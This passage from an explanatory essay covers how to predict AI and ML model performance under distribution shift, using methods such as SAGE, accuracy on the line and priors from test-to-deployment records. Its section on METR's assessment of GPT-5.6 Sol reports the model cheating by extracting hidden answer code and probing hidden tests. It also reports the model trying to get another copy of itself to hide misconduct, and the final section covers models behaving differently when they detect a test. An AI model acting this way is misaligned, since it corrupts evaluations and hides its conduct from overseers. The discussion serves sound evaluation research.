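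The blood-lead data are also a useful check because they fit the random-shift model poorly. For surveys many years apart, the differences between years did not follow the normal pattern the model predicts, but SAGE still reduced the error for most pairs. In sales data from ten shops, which did fit this pattern, SAGE improved on the source predictor for all nine new shops and came close to the best possible γ. Entropy balancing did as well or better at three. A version for neural networks, trained on Medicare payments to Californian hospitals, cut the error by about 26 to 39 per cent in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin but made almost no difference in Missouri and Indiana.

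SAGE's summaries include average outcomes from the deployment site, information the earlier tests did not allow, and this may explain part of its success. Neither 2026 paper compares its method with averaging over a list of discrete transfer models or with a trimmed or redescending estimator. The results show that measured shifts can supply a useful prior, but not which of the two main families of methods works better.

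### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy on the line is another regularity that can serve as a transfer model. When machine-learning researchers test many models on a benchmark and again on shifted data, and plot one score against the other, the points often lie close to a straight line. In another invented example, three earlier versions of the X-ray program scored 70, 75 and 80 per cent on the developer's benchmark and 55, 61 and 67 per cent at the tenth hospital. The line through these points has a slope of 1.2, so a new version that scores 85 per cent on the benchmark should score about 73 per cent at the hospital.

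The line gives information that data from the nine source hospitals could not, because the earlier versions' results come from the tenth hospital. It also corrects for an average loss of accuracy, which averaging or trimming the benchmark scores would not do.

Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports the largest body of evidence, from more than 100,000 models and 60 shifts in images and text. In most cases, the line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the shifted data held across different designs, training methods and amounts of training data. To separate shift from overfitting, Miller and his colleagues repeated the original procedure for a popular reading comprehension test to make a new test set from the same kind of text. They found no sign that years of reuse had inflated the scores. On text from other domains, all the models'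 scores fell substantially, but their ranking often stayed the same. A benchmark may therefore show which of two models is better while giving a poor estimate of how well either will work.

*CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers under gradually increasing changes to the images, found that larger models lost less accuracy. Within one model family, however, this advantage came from the larger models' higher accuracy on the original images. It disappeared after adjustment for that accuracy, leaving a correlation of −0.36 between size and accuracy under shift.

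The same adjustment matters when researchers use scores on one shifted test to predict scores on another. If better models do better on every test, scores on any two shifted tests will be correlated, even if neither test measures robustness specifically. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore tests a language model at several points in its training, subtracts from each shifted-test score the value predicted from the model's ordinary test score, and correlates the remainders.

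The line fails when models rely on a feature whose relation to the label changes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a test with coloured digits, where colour helps to predict the label in two domains but has the opposite relation to it in a third. Standard methods had high accuracy in the first two domains and poor accuracy in the third. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), ordinary models did worse than chance on medical data when the researchers created an extreme false correlation in training and reversed it in testing. A model that makes better use of such a correlation scores higher on the benchmark and lower in deployment, so the line slopes downwards.

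Tests for reliance on spurious correlations can give conflicting results. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared how training methods performed on the groups of images they handled worst. Results on two of the benchmarks, Waterbirds and NICO++, were negatively correlated, so a method that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

A shift can also be so large that the model stops responding to its input. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Far from the training data, such a network gives the same answer for every case, so its accuracy is the share of cases for which that answer is right. This share was low for forest types at unfamiliar elevations. For income among women, the shift raised the network's accuracy, because the constant answer "low income" was right more often than its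 usual predictions had been.

Models that always give one answer can also make a linear relation look stronger than it is. If they make up half of the models in a plot and the rest work normally, the points form two clusters. A straight line then fits well even if there is no relation within either cluster. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns of misleading predictions of this kind for models trained on uncurated text data.

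*OODBench* (2026), which tests models that combine images and language, found that shifted examples lowered different models' scores by more similar amounts than difficult examples did, so a similar drop across models is a sign of shift. Higher accuracy does not guarantee that a model can detect unfamiliar inputs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 image classifiers, detection of unfamiliar images improved as classifier accuracy rose to about 76 per cent, then declined slightly at higher accuracies.

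An analyst can combine the line with a second transfer model in which the line does not hold. The share of past shifts under which the line held is a reasonable starting point for the weights, if the new shift and the new model resemble those in the record.

### One AI system, three scores

In tests of current AI systems, the choice of transfer model can matter more than the amount of data. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a system's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. It does not measure how long the system itself runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

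GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would score its work. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
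|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

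To see what averaging would do here, treat the three figures as the predictions of three candidate models and take 270 hours as exact, although it is only a lower bound. A geometric average suits quantities that differ by large factors. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ it is

11.3^w₁ × 71^w₂ × 270^w₃.

Equal weights give about 60 hours. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an analyst who trusts the standard method most, give about 27 hours, and the same weights in reverse order give about 132. These averages are illustrative, and METR did not calculate them. The answer depends on the prior because all three figures come from the same runs, which cannot show which scoring rule is right. Robust estimation does not help either. The median is 71 hours, as is the mean after trimming one figure from each end, but 71 is in the middle only because the rule that discards data is a compromise between the other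 two.

If the evaluator wants to know how often the system would have succeeded without cheating, each rule for scoring the runs where it cheated makes a different assumption. Counting those runs as failures assumes that the system would have failed all of them, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded in all of them. Discarding them assumes that it would have succeeded as often as in the other runs on similar tasks. This is the missing-at-random assumption from Gustafson's HIV survey, where some people had no test result.

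In an invented example, 100 runs on tasks of a given length include 30 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 40 runs with cheating. The success rate is 30 per cent if the runs with cheating count as failures, 70 per cent if they count as successes and 50 per cent if they are excluded. If the evaluator closes the loopholes and repeats those 40 runs, and the system succeeds in 10, the rate is 40 per cent. The repeated runs provide evidence of how the system performs on these tasks without cheating. Averaging the first three rates would have hidden the lack of that evidence.

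The right scoring rule also depends on what the score is meant to predict. A company that wants working software should count a program that passes its tests without working as a failure. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system could get around security controls has reason to treat a successful exploit as evidence of ability. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often systems cheat, so even the share of affected runs may differ in deployment.

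METR based its overall judgement on evidence from outside the test, namely OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems in software and research tasks. This is informal Bayesian reasoning that gives more weight to a prior from earlier systems than to a measurement that depends on the scoring rule.

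### From test behaviour to deployment

Setting a prior on the gap between test and deployment performance requires records of both. Miller lists failures that benchmark scores did not predict, including programs that detect pneumonia or sepsis at one hospital and fail at another, and a model of house prices whose errors cost hundreds of millions of dollars. These cases show that large gaps occur, but to estimate how often, an analyst would also need records of the deployments that went as expected.

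Suppose a developer has measured how often each of eight earlier systems broke its instructions, both in tests and in use. On average the two rates agree, and the natural logarithm of their ratio has a standard deviation of 0.7. If a ninth system breaks its instructions in 1 per cent of tests, a standard Bayesian calculation that treats the log ratios as normally distributed gives a 95 per cent range of 0.17 to 5.8 per cent for its rate in use. Records of 100 earlier systems with the same spread would narrow the range to 0.25 to 4.0 per cent.

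Trimming could hide the kind of failure that the developer most needs to anticipate. Suppose one of the earlier systems had misbehaved twenty times as often in use as in tests. If the other systems' ratios centre on 1 with the same spread, the biweight would give that system about 3 per cent of full weight. The resulting range would describe the typical system more precisely but leave out that failure.

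METR's assessment contains a small comparison of this type. The model cheated in METR's own tests, and OpenAI's monitoring of the model's internal use had found related behaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. The two sources agree on the kind of misbehaviour, but they do not give comparable rates from which to estimate a gap. METR relied on OpenAI for information about the internal incidents. OpenAI also reviewed the post before publication, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

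A prior drawn from such records is less reliable when the new system can recognise a test. The prior assumes that the new system's gap between test and deployment comes from the same distribution as the earlier gaps, which may not hold if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, a measured failure rate of 1 per cent corresponds to 10 per cent when it does not suspect a test, well outside the range that eight earlier systems suggested. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that if future models visibly misbehave much less, that could be a reason for more concern, because they may have learned to avoid detection, and evaluators cannot rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.
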